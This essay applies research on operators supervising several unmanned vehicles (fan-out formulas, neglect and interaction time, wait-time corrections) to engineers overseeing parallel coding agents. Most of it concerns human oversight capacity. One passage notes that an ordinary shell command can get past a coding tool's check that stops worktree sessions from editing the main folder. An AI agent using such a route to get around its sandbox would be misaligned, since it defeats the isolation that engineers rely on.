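# How many coding agents can one engineer supervise? What studies of operators controlling several unmanned vehicles can and cannot tell us

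## Terms needed to compare vehicle operators with engineers

A coding agent is a program, driven by a large language model, that carries out a software task by itself. It reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again. Many engineers now run several at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026), a Microsoft Research study, describes a developer with three agents in three windows, one working on a web-page feature, one on a server bug and one writing tests. Suppose the test-writing agent is busy and needs nothing. The agent on the server bug has stopped to ask what the developer wants. The agent on the web page reports that it has finished, and the developer must check the result before accepting it.

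An operator at a ground station might supervise three reconnaissance drones. The first is flying its route on autopilot. The second is circling until the operator decides what to do about a restricted zone on its planned route. The third has photographed its area and reported the job complete, but nobody has checked whether the pictures show what the mission needed.

Since the early 2000s, researchers have measured how many vehicles one operator can keep working effectively, a number they call fan-out, and have built formulas to predict it. Measurements of engineers supervising coding agents are newer and fewer, so one might apply the vehicle results to them. The two jobs look similar, and working out how similar they are requires some terms from both fields.

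### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Vehicle operators and engineers supervising coding agents both do supervisory control, which means they set goals and step in at intervals while a computer handles the work in between. In Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Supervisory control*, people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that closes the control loop itself, meaning it measures a result and corrects for it without waiting for a person. An autopilot does this when it reads the altitude and adjusts the controls, and a coding agent does it when it runs the tests, reads the failure and edits the code again. The word "continually" fits the engineer less well. An agent produces output constantly, but one developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed found the long logs "overwhelming" and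 asked for summaries instead.

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) review the experiments in which one person controlled several unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). They divide the control of a UAV into three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop is navigation, which covers waypoints, arrival times and areas to avoid. The outermost loop is the mission, where someone reads the sensors and decides how to respond. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, and an operator who has to fly one UAV by hand has little attention left for anything else. All the UAV experiments in the review had automated the innermost loop.

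These loops have only rough counterparts in coding. Typing edits and running commands corresponds to keeping the aircraft in the air. Choosing which files to change, and in what order, resembles navigation. Deciding what the software should do, and whether the result does it, corresponds to the mission. A coding agent takes over the typing and much of the navigation, so the engineer has roughly the same role as the operators in those experiments.

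*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles. Later researchers took from it a ten-level scale of how much the computer decides, which Cummings and colleagues condensed to six bands. The right-hand column below adds a coding example for each band.

| Level on the ten-point scale | What the computer does | An example from coding |
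|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | Writing code in a plain text editor |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | An editor lists every function that would fit |
| 3 | Offers a selection of alternatives | A chat assistant proposes a few ways to fix a bug |
| 4–5 | Suggests one action and performs it if the person approves | An agent displays a command and waits for a yes |
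| 6 | Suggests one action and performs it unless the person vetoes it in time | A tool announces a command and runs it after a countdown |
| 7–10 | Decides and acts without the person | An agent runs any command on a list the engineer approved beforehand |

Levels 4 and 5 are management by consent, in which the machine waits until the operator approves, so an inattentive operator loses time. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the machine goes ahead unless the operator intervenes, so inattention lets errors through.

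The Patriot missile system, which worked by exception in the Iraq war, shows how badly the second arrangement can fail. Its operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people, according to Cummings and colleagues. Its displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators admitted that they lacked training on it. Cummings and colleagues consider this a case of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's recommendation without checking it.

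Experiments do not settle whether management by consent or management by exception is better. In studies by Ruff and colleagues that the review covers, operators with up to four drones performed best under consent and also trusted the system most. Cummings and Mitchell, in earlier work on scheduling tasks for several drones, found that management by exception could improve performance. Consent gives the operator more work, since each vehicle adds decisions that only the operator can make. It is also a weaker safeguard than one might hope. Dunlap tested a system in which combat drones proposed plans for an operator to accept or reject, and noted that operators had grown used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and as a result hit more things that were not targets. An engineer who has approved forty harmless commands in a row faces a similar risk of approving the next one out of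 habit.

Coding tools mix these levels within a single task. A permission prompt is management by consent. *Parallel sessions and subagents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the coding tool Claude Code, advises engineers to adjust the settings so that agents do not wait for approval of commands the organisation considers safe. Those commands then run with no veto period, which puts them in the bottom row of the table, beyond management by exception. The finished code may still wait for an engineer to accept it, which is management by consent again. Cummings and colleagues had the same difficulty with vehicles and recorded a range of levels, because in many simulations the level was not fixed.

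Cummings and colleagues merged levels 7 to 10 of the scale because the person can take no action at any of them. This fairly describes a missile after launch, but it does not carry over well to coding agents. Full autonomy is less final during a coding task because an engineer can often discard what an agent did an hour ago, provided the agent worked on a separate copy of the code.

### Situation awareness

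Whatever the level of automation, someone who intervenes only occasionally has to know what is happening. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness. The usual definition, from Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, an operator perceives that a drone has begun to circle, understands that a restricted zone is the reason, and projects that if it circles for another ten minutes it will lack the fuel to finish the search.

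The engineer also needs all three levels. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers from their own research organisation, all experienced with parallel agents, and heard about failures at different levels. One participant would come across another window and find that "it's stuck there", waiting for an answer, which is a failure of perception. Another returned to a window and could not remember what the agent's instructions had been. This was a failure of comprehension, because the person could see the screen but no longer knew what it meant. A failure of projection would be not foreseeing that two agents are about to change the same file.

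Better displays help most with perception. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) announced the release of such a display, called agent view, which lists all of an engineer's background agents on one screen. According to Anthropic's *Agent view*, the manual for the feature, agents that need an answer appear above those still working, and a panel shows the question and how long the agent has been waiting. The display lets the engineer notice which agents need an answer, but it helps less with understanding, because the heading "Completed" covers agents that finished, failed or were stopped, and the engineer has to look closer to tell them apart.

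Automation does not remove the need for awareness, and may make awareness harder to maintain. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) estimated how many vehicles one operator could control in a highly automated system managed by exception. Their estimate was 36% lower when the model included the time vehicles waited because the operator had lost awareness than when it left out waiting altogether.

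### Sessions, branches and worktrees

For engineers, the unit to count is the session, which is one coding agent working on one task in its own window or workspace. An engineer starts the session and responds to the agent. The definition has to be this narrow because agents can start other agents. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* distinguishes the sessions that an engineer dispatches from subagents, which are helpers inside one session that report back to it, and from agent teams, in which a lead agent divides up the work. A session with ten subagents is still one session because the engineer has one conversation to follow. But the number of sessions can understate how much the engineer has to review. One Claude Code command splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which opens its own pull request (a proposed change that someone has to accept or reject), so an engineer supervising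 one session may have 30 results to judge.

Engineers open a second session mostly because the first one leaves them waiting. In the interviews by Long and colleagues, the consistent reason for starting another agent was having to wait for one to finish working or for a build to run. One participant said, "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen." *The coming coordination calamity*, a software engineer's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, gives the same reason and adds a warning from computing, where extra threads of work speed a program up until the overhead of managing them exceeds the gain. The spare time can disappear quickly. A participant in the Microsoft study who ran five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

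Some programmers found reviewing, rather than waiting, to be the real constraint. In *New trend*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who at first doubted the value of running agents in parallel because he could barely review the output of one. He later accepted it for tasks that add little to the load of his main work. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Gergely that he now starts parallel agents less often because there is only so much he can review. These are accounts from two experienced programmers, not measurements, but the disagreement matters because an idle engineer has room for another session, while one who is behind on reviewing does not, even if every session is running smoothly.

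Two sessions on the same project also need a way to avoid changing each other's files. Most engineers store a project's history in the version-control program Git. A branch is a separate line of changes within that history, which the engineer can later merge into the main version or discard. An ordinary project folder has only one branch open at a time, so the sessions need separate folders as well as separate branches. Git lets one project have several working folders, called worktrees, each with its own branch open. Anthropic recommends a separate worktree for each session, so that one session can build a feature while another fixes a bug.

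*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that without this separation, one agent overwrites a file that another is editing, and tests fail for reasons unrelated to the current work. With it, conflicts still occur, but they surface when someone merges the branches, where standard tools detect them and the engineer can see them.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared agents sharing one folder, where a manager agent told them to keep to different files, with agents that each had their own worktree. On PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce research papers, a single agent scored 57.2%, agents in a shared folder scored slightly lower at 55.5%, and agents in worktrees scored 63.3%. On Commit0-Lite, where the file structure is explicit from the start, agents in a shared folder did better than a single agent, scoring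 56.1% against 53.1%, and agents in worktrees scored 59.1%. A program did all the managing in these tests, so the results don't show how much attention a human supervisor would have needed.

Worktrees also isolate agents less completely than separate airspace isolates vehicles. They share Git's stored history, and a permission an engineer grants permanently in one worktree normally applies in all of them. Claude Code blocks direct edits to the main folder from a session in a worktree, but Anthropic says an ordinary shell command that copies a file there can get past the check. If an agent sends an email or deletes a database, discarding its branch does not undo the action.

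### Span of control

Span of control, the management term for the number of people who report to a manager, sounds similar to the number of agents an engineer can supervise. The two already overlap in practice. Surfing Complexity quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, as saying that AI allowed his company to give each manager more direct reports, and remarks that those managers may soon have to coordinate agents as well.

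A common rule of thumb is that a manager should have five to nine subordinates. Those subordinates are people who remember last week's conversation, settle many problems among themselves and are accountable for their own work. An engineer can't assume any of this of a coding session. The number of sessions an engineer can supervise also depends on two times that the rule isn't based on: how long a session can run before it needs an answer, and how long its code takes to check.

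Gergely offers a closer human comparison: a senior engineer who reviews the code changes in two to five streams of work while others interrupt. This comparison measures the work to be checked rather than headcount, but it is one former manager's impression of his best people.

### Limits of the person, the machine and the task

Even for robots, the question of how many one person can manage has no single answer. According to *Teams*, a chapter of an online survey of human–robot interaction, the number depends on how autonomous the robot is, what the task demands and how the person and robot communicate. *Teams* describes fan-out as an upper bound only for robots that are identical and independent of each other. Some researchers call the question ill-formed when the robots serve mainly to gather information. Their objection is somewhat persuasive for coding agents too, because a coding session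 also produces something that a person has to read and interpret.

The vehicle experiments support the idea that the number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on the task. In the combat-drone study that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators with a light workload did well whatever decision support they had, but their performance fell under a heavy workload. A limit measured under the light workload would therefore have been wrong for the heavy one.

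A limit measured in a drone experiment is of little use to an engineer until we know what caused it. Operators in a study might begin to fail at six drones because people need time to work out what is happening after looking away. That limit comes from the person, and engineers should expect something similar. If the operators fail because each drone needs a new instruction every two minutes, the limit comes from the drone and would not apply to an engineer whose sessions run for forty minutes. If they fail because the experimenters made targets appear faster than anyone could identify them, the limit is specific to that task. For each measured limit, we need to know how much of it comes from the person, the machine and the task.

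## Estimating a first ceiling from running time and attention time

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes after each prompt and then stops with a question or a result. The engineer needs 5 minutes to read it, decide what to do next and send another prompt. While that agent works, the engineer can give four other sessions 5 minutes each, for a total of five sessions.

The times in this example are invented, but robotics researchers estimate fan-out using a formula with the same arithmetic. They use two versions, one of which gives a fan-out of five here and the other four.

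### Counting the sessions that are open

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the formula by fitting one kind of time into another. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it to restore its performance. If three interaction times fit into one neglect time, the person can look after three other robots while the first one runs, so the total is four:

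fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, state the same formula and call its result an ideal upper bound. A schedule for the five sessions shows why. The engineer attends to session A from minute 0 to minute 5, to B until minute 10, and so on to E, which takes until minute 25. Session A received its prompt at minute 5 and runs for 20 minutes, so it stops at minute 25, when the engineer is free. No session waits, and the engineer is never idle. A sixth session would make each session wait 5 minutes in every round. A single reply that took 10 minutes instead of 5 would also cause 5-minute waits, at least in the next round.

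In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) derive the formula from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. They calculate this share by dividing interaction effort (roughly, interaction time) by the sum of interaction effort and neglect time. In the example, each session takes 5 / 25, or 20%, of the engineer's time, so five sessions take all of it.

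This version shows that longer runs do not always allow more sessions. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the robot takes up a larger share of the person's time. An engineer who spends 15 minutes on a detailed specification and gets a 40-minute run has the same problem. The session now takes 15 / 55 of the engineer's time, or 27%, and the ceiling falls from 5 to 3.7. The specification may still be worth writing for the quality of the code.

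The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent. When they differ, Crandall and colleagues replace it with a test: each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to interact with all the others. For example, an engineer might supervise three sessions: a refactoring job that runs for 40 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, a test-writing job that runs for 20 and needs 5, and a bug fix that runs for 12 and needs 4. The first two pass. The bug fix fails because it runs for only 12 minutes, and the other two can together keep the engineer busy for 15. It won't have to wait in every round, since the refactoring job rarely needs attention, but the engineer can't guarantee to serve all three sessions on time.

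Independence means that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. In a study where the robots weren't independent, Crandall and colleagues used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly another 24, each controlling three robots, would collect nine goals in a maze. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished much faster than predicted, because any robot could collect any goal. They spread the robots out, waited for goals to appear and ignored any robot with no goal nearby. An engineer can seldom do this with agent sessions, since each agent has its own task and little information about the others'.

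### Counting the sessions that are running

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, use a formula without the "+ 1":

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time starts when the robot receives a command and ends when it stops making progress or receives another command. A robot can be active while someone watches it, so activity time and neglect time are not always equal. Olsen and Wood connect them through overlap (O), the share of the interaction time (IT) during which the robot is also active:

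activity time = O × IT + neglect time

A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so its overlap is close to 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, so the formula correctly gives one car per driver. A factory robot does nothing while a technician sets it up, so its overlap is 0, but after a day of setup it may run unattended for months.

Dividing the equation by interaction time gives activity time / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + O, so the results of the two formulas differ by 1 − O. The difference is zero if the machine keeps working throughout the interaction and one if it stops for the whole interaction.

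A coding agent that has asked a question usually stops until it gets an answer. If it never runs while the engineer is dealing with it, its activity time and neglect time are both 20 minutes, so Olsen and Wood's formula gives 20 / 5 = 4 and the other formula gives 5. Both are right, because the formula using activity time gives the average number of sessions running, while the one using neglect time gives the number open. At any moment in the schedule above, four agents are running and the engineer is dealing with the fifth. An engineer deciding how many sessions to open needs the number based on neglect time. Anyone comparing a published fan-out with their own setup should check which of the two the researchers counted.

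The ceiling also falls when the engineer watches the agent work, because running time and attention time then overlap. Suppose the engineer watches the first 2 minutes of every run to make sure the agent has understood. The agent still runs for 20 minutes, but interaction time is now 7 minutes and neglect time is 18. The ceiling on open sessions drops from 5 to 18 / 7 + 1, or about 3.6, with 2.9 of them running on average.

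### Testing the formula with robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood tested their formula on simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. The person dragged a marker to where a robot should go, and the robot tried to reach it. "Simple" robots drove straight ahead until they hit an obstacle. "Bounce" robots deflected off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends. "Plan" robots could see a short distance and planned a route within it. All three types had the same controls, and the screen showed only the parts of the maze that robots had visited.

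In early trials, some of the paid students didn't try very hard. Olsen and Wood therefore put eight people in a room and had them race for cash prizes, which raised fan-out and made it more uniform. Each person ran eight races with 10 targets and 18 robots, more than anyone could use, in mazes with an obstacle density of 35%. Olsen and Wood counted the active robots at regular intervals and took the average as the fan-out. They repeated the races at a density of 22%, and again at 35% with a lower screen resolution, so that people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

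| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% with scrolling | Interaction effort, 35% | Interaction effort, 22% | Interaction effort, 35% with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 | 3.06 | 2.88 | 4.48 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 | 2.77 | 3.38 | 3.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 | 2.88 | 2.69 | 3.63 |

The better robots ran longer between commands, and fan-out rose roughly in proportion. In the 35% maze, the plan robots had 3.3 times the activity time of the simple robots and 3.5 times the fan-out. The easier maze helped the plan robots most. With the scrolling screen, the robots were as capable as before, but each one took more effort to direct, and fan-out fell.

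This supports the formula only indirectly, because Olsen and Wood calculated interaction effort by dividing activity time by fan-out. They could not time the participants' attention directly, since most of it is thinking, which they had no way to observe. They could, however, test whether the calculated effort stayed the same when the robots changed and the controls did not. In the first two sets of races it stayed near 3, with no statistically significant difference between robot types, but with only eight participants they could have missed a moderate difference.

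The formula failed when fan-out was close to 1. On the scrolling screen, simple robots needed significantly more effort than the other two types, although the controls were identical. Olsen and Wood observed that participants were almost fully occupied with one simple robot, entering command after command with very little planning. With the better robots, participants spent more of their time planning. An engineer who sends one agent a string of short prompts and reads every reply as it appears is working the way participants did with the simple robots. Interaction time measured under those conditions is a poor guide to how much time each session would need if the engineer ran five.

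Interaction time also changes at higher fan-outs. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots to choose one, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem and entering the command. The first two should grow with the number of robots, so the formula treats interaction time as fixed even though it depends on the fan-out being calculated. An engineer who has measured 5 minutes per reply with two sessions open should expect somewhat more with five open.

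### Why faster agents can mean fewer sessions

Olsen and Wood also varied the robots' speed. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, so it needs attention sooner. Raising the speed of the bounce robots from 3 to 15 cut their activity time from 13.54 to 4.04 and their fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62. Simple robots at speed 9 had a fan-out of 0.89, so people could not keep even one moving all the time.

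The lower fan-out did not mean that less was happening. Multiplying the speed by the average number of active robots gives a rough figure for the ground they covered. For the bounce robots it rises from about 13 to 24, an increase of roughly 80%. For the simple robots it stays between 7 and 8 at every speed tested. A simple robot stops at the first obstacle, so each command buys about the same distance however fast the robot drives, and the person's rate of giving commands sets the pace. (Ground covered is not the same as targets found, which was the purpose of the exercise.)

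The example with coding agents works the same way. At the ceiling of five sessions, the engineer sends a reply every 5 minutes, or 12 an hour. If a new model does the same work in 10 minutes instead of 20, the ceiling falls to 10 / 5 + 1 = 3. Three sessions still take up all the engineer's time and produce 12 finished turns an hour, so the other two would only add time spent waiting for the engineer.

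Output rises if the engineer was below the ceiling before. Three of the slower agents finish 3 turns every 25 minutes, or about 7 an hour, while three of the faster ones finish 12 an hour. Output can also rise if the engineer was already at the ceiling, because three sessions are easier to keep track of than five. If each reply now takes 4 minutes, three sessions complete a round in 14 minutes, which is nearly 13 turns an hour. Olsen and Wood found a similar effect with their bounce robots. Interaction effort fell from 3.51 at the lowest speed to about 2.5 at the two highest.

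The number of sessions is a poor measure of productivity. Olsen and Goodrich point out that anyone can increase a robot's neglect time by slowing it down, which doesn't help if the goal is to reach the target quickly. An engineer who moves from three fast agents to five slow ones has a higher fan-out but may well get less done.

### Finding out how long an agent can run unattended

The formula needs accurate times to give a good estimate, and neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich describe neglect time with a curve that shows how a robot's effectiveness declines after a person stops paying attention to it. Neglect time is how long the curve takes to fall to the lowest effectiveness one chooses to accept. A harder task makes the curve fall sooner.

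Before the races, Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. This consistently overestimated neglect time. On the videotapes they saw people notice a dead end ahead and redirect the robot long before it got stuck. People also distrusted the robots and gave them nearer goals than they could have handled. Olsen and Wood also lacked a good measure of how much of the robots' active time people spent watching them. They switched to measuring activity time while people were using the robots, and this fitted the formula better.

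A vendor's demonstration of an agent working alone for hours measures how long the agent can keep going on that task, but it is weak evidence of how soon an engineer would step in. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted close to an hour or longer, and users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. The developers are early adopters, and many turns were presumably short because the request was small, so these figures do not show the limit of what agents can do. But they suggest that anyone who uses an hour as the running time in the formula needs evidence from their own work.

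Another option is to prevent people from stepping in. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished with a robot, the program locked it for a random time, up to 60 seconds for the most autonomous type. Meanwhile, the student drove a second robot or did two-digit sums. Varying the lock time let the researchers plot how performance declined. After 30 seconds, robots that followed a series of waypoints were still working at about 40% capacity, while those that took directions one junction at a time, or from a joystick, were at or near zero.

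The second task also made the measured interaction times more realistic, because the students had been thinking about something else when they returned to each robot. An engineer who times replies while running a single session misses this effect.

Crandall and colleagues also show that neglect time is shorter when the robots must perform better on average. The person has to return to each robot sooner, so the ceiling drops. The same agent might have a neglect time of 20 minutes if the engineer only wants it to keep working, but 8 minutes if the engineer wants to catch a wrong approach before the agent builds on it.

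Measuring during normal use avoids the overestimate but can produce an underestimate. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had 12 people supervise teams of two to eight simulated robots. The robots were the same in every team, yet measured neglect time was 22 seconds in teams of two and 52 seconds in teams of eight. They counted neglect time as ending when the person returned to the robot, even if it was still doing well, and someone with only two robots has time to return early. Their average times give a ceiling of about 2.2 robots for teams of two (the paper reports 2.45) and 4.3 for teams of eight. An engineer who measures with two sessions open could likewise conclude that two is about the limit. Supporting that conclusion requires repeating the measurement with more sessions.

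### Reading the times from a session log

Four logged events are enough for a first estimate: the engineer sends a prompt, the agent stops or asks a question, the engineer opens the session, and the engineer replies. Crandall and Cummings worked out their times from similar records, using clicks on the button that selected a robot, other mouse activity, and the moment a robot reached its goal.

| Quantity | How to find it in the log |
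|---|---|
| Activity time | From sending the prompt until the agent stops, asks a question or receives another prompt |
| Interaction time | From opening the session until replying, plus any time spent watching the agent run or preparing the prompt elsewhere |
| Overlap | The share of interaction time during which the agent is running |
| Neglect time | Activity time minus the part the engineer spent on that session |
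| Wait time | From when the agent stops or asks until the engineer opens the session |

Suppose the engineer sends a prompt at 10:00, the agent asks a question at 10:20, and the engineer opens the session at 10:23 and replies at 10:28. Activity time is 20 minutes, wait time is 3 and interaction time is 5. Of these events, a simple log is most likely to lack the opening of the session. Without it, all 8 minutes between question and reply count as interaction time, and the estimated ceiling is 3.5 instead of 5.

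The averages should cover turns, not whole sessions. The logs Baumann and colleagues collected contain about 13 prompts per session, so an engineer can go through this cycle many times in one session.

Measuring overlap requires data on where the engineer is looking. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of what people do while an agent works, logged the length of each wait and whether the user stayed on the agent's browser tab or went elsewhere. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) is more detailed, assigning every moment of a recorded session to exactly one state, with separate states for monitoring an agent as it works, reviewing its output, writing a prompt and being idle. It counts momentary events, such as approving an action, separately from time. Its monitoring state is close to what Olsen and Wood call overlap.

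Such records can't show whether anyone is thinking about what is in an open window. Olsen and Goodrich had the same difficulty telling whether a robot's user was working or daydreaming. The log also leaves out time spent planning a task on paper or in another program, although that time is part of the attention the session needs.

A larger problem is that a running agent may not be making progress. Olsen and Wood could treat every moving robot as effective because their controls ensured that a moving robot was always getting closer to its marker. Nothing ensures this for coding agents. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into what users committed. Some of the rest may have been useful exploration, but counting every logged minute of running as progress will overestimate both neglect time and the ceiling.

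### Task saturation

Adding robots sometimes stops helping even though the operator has attention to spare. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation and describe two ways it can happen. There may be too few targets, so that a third robot has nothing to do in a maze with only two. The maze may also be too crowded for more robots, which would get in each other's way even if there were plenty of targets.

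Olsen and Wood encountered the second kind in their early tests. All the robots started in one corner, so only a few could reach unexplored ground. People concentrated on those leading robots, and the measured fan-out was low for reasons unrelated to attention. Spreading the robots around the edge of the maze solved the problem. Saturation also appeared towards the end of each run, when few targets remained and fewer robots were active. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo later identified task saturation as a limit when several operators supervised robots together.

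A software project can also limit the number of useful agents, either because it has too few tasks or because the tasks interfere with one another. Long and colleagues demonstrate their planning tool with an imaginary developer who has five tasks. Two of the tasks change the same file, and another tests behaviour that an agent has yet to write, so only three can start at once. When the developer asks whether more agents would finish the work sooner, the tool reports that a fourth session would not reduce the number of rounds. If each agent ran for 20 minutes and needed 5 minutes of attention, she would have time for five sessions, but the project has work for only three.

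## Correcting the ceiling for sessions left waiting

The ceiling of five sessions in the 20-and-5-minute example holds only if each agent stops just as the engineer becomes free. Real agents stop whenever they finish or get stuck. If two stop in the same minute, one has to wait. If an agent stops while the engineer is looking elsewhere, it may wait much longer, because nobody knows it has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell worked out a correction for waits like these.

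### Three kinds of waiting

They distinguish three reasons a drone may have to wait. An interaction wait is the time a drone spends doing nothing useful while the operator deals with it, for example by planning a way out of a danger area. A queue wait occurs because people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a second drone in trouble has to wait until the operator has finished with the first. A wait due to lost situation awareness occurs when a drone needs help but the operator hasn't realised it.

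The corrected formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time here means queue waits plus unnoticed waits. It excludes interaction waits, which are already part of interaction time. Wait time goes in the denominator because it affects the vehicle in the same way as a longer interaction. Once a drone's useful run is over, it does nothing of value until the operator has reached it and dealt with it.

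If each coding session in the example waits an average of 4 minutes after its 20-minute run, the ceiling drops from 5 to 3.2 (20 / 9 + 1). If the average wait is 10 minutes, the ceiling is 2.3.

Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person can control. A weakness of the correction is that it counts the time a session waits in the queue as if it used up the engineer's attention, when the engineer is replying to another session during that time.

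### An experiment with four drones

To find out how long vehicles wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were military officers or officer trainees, and none had operated drones professionally. The drones flew planned routes by themselves and had to fire at each target within a short window. The operators rerouted them around new threats, dealt with added and cancelled targets, sent faulty drones home and answered questions from a simulated commander.

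Each person had 90 to 120 minutes of training and then completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that called for replanning and one with 13. In the busier session, two or three of these events could fall within the same minute. Three people used each of four kinds of decision support:

| Decision support | What it gave the operator |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets, deadlines and arrival times |
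| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline for each drone |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted periods of heavy workload highlighted and a suggested change to relieve each one |
| Super-active | The timeline, with the computer arming and firing by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

Waiting averaged 81.5 seconds in interaction, 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds unnoticed. These appear to be totals for a whole session, not the lengths of single waits. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller report on the same experiment, lists them with other measures taken once per session, such as the performance score. It also reports that at least one drone was waiting for an average of 346 seconds per session, or 19% of the half hour.

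Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones, although the increase could be due to chance. The queue accounted for only 5% and 11%. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that one operator left a drone circling a target for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following its plan. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, so on a real mission this would have been closer to 20 minutes.

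The unnoticed share may be somewhat too high because of how the researchers sorted the waits. Mitchell and colleagues reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, drone positions, screenshots and an observer's notes. If the operator had selected the drone that needed help, they recorded an interaction wait. If the operator was busy with another drone and then turned quickly to the waiting one, they recorded a queue wait. They attributed all other waiting time to lost awareness. In one session, an overloaded operator gave up on a drone's targets and let it circle for over seven minutes while he successfully guided two of the others. He presumably knew it was there, but this rule would class most of that time as unnoticed.

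When Cummings and Mitchell then put the waits from the busier sessions into their formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. In the coding example, waiting about 4 minutes after each run would reduce capacity by 36%, and waiting about 26 minutes would reduce it by 67%.

### Why the active aid backfired

The active aid should have reduced waiting. It warned operators up to 15 minutes ahead that several drones would need attention at the same time, and suggested asking headquarters to postpone one of the targets. People who used it did as well as everyone else in the quieter sessions but had the lowest scores in the busier ones, significantly below those of people whose computer armed and fired automatically.

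The warnings caused trouble because operators tried to remove every highlighted conflict from the whole schedule, although the suggestions dealt with one conflict at a time and resolving one could create another later. In the busier session, they made an average of 27 requests for postponement, compared with 5 by people with the plain table. Headquarters was very likely to agree to a request made 15 minutes ahead and certain to refuse one made at the last moment, but operators often kept asking until the deadline passed. Cummings and Mitchell also note that a bottleneck predicted for the next 5 minutes was highly likely to happen and one predicted for 10 to 15 minutes ahead was much less likely, but operators under pressure treated the two alike.

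Drones that needed help waited while operators rearranged the future schedule. People with the active or passive timeline often neglected the map, and some flew drones through danger areas that were visible on it. The delays accumulated, and with the active timeline, most of the queueing in the busier sessions came late, when several difficult problems had built up. People with the plain table had to keep comparing it with the clock on the map screen, so they looked at both, and their unnoticed waits did not increase significantly in the busier session.

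An engineer could have the same problem with a planning tool that forecasts which agents will finish at the same time and offers to reorder their tasks. Even with a correct forecast, the engineer could lose time by improving the plan while an agent waits for a one-line answer.

### Why automatic firing did not remove the waiting

With the super-active system, a drone that reached its target no longer had to wait for the operator to click, and total waiting time was lower than with any other kind of support. Predicted capacity still fell by 36%, because the computer took over only arming and firing. The operator still had to reroute drones around new threats and respond to cancelled targets, and could fail to notice when either was necessary.

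The system also left operators with little spare attention. They took about as long to answer the commander's questions as people with the plain table, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest they had to work harder to follow events they weren't controlling. They destroyed more cancelled targets than people with the passive or active timeline, which Cummings and Mitchell consider possible evidence of automation bias. But there were only eight such errors in the entire experiment, and the difference between the four kinds of support was not statistically significant.

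Approving safe commands in advance has a similarly limited effect on coding agents. They no longer wait for permission to run the tests, but they still wait for answers to questions about how a feature should behave, and the engineer still has to notice when an agent has misunderstood the task.

### How much 12 people can show

With three people per kind of support, one weak operator could change a group's result considerably. Unnoticed waiting ranged from 10 seconds in one session to 831 in another. Overall, it did not differ significantly among the four groups, and the difference between the active and super-active groups in the busier sessions was only just significant. The figures of 36% and 67% should therefore not be read as properties of those two kinds of automation. Cummings and Mitchell caution that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalise.

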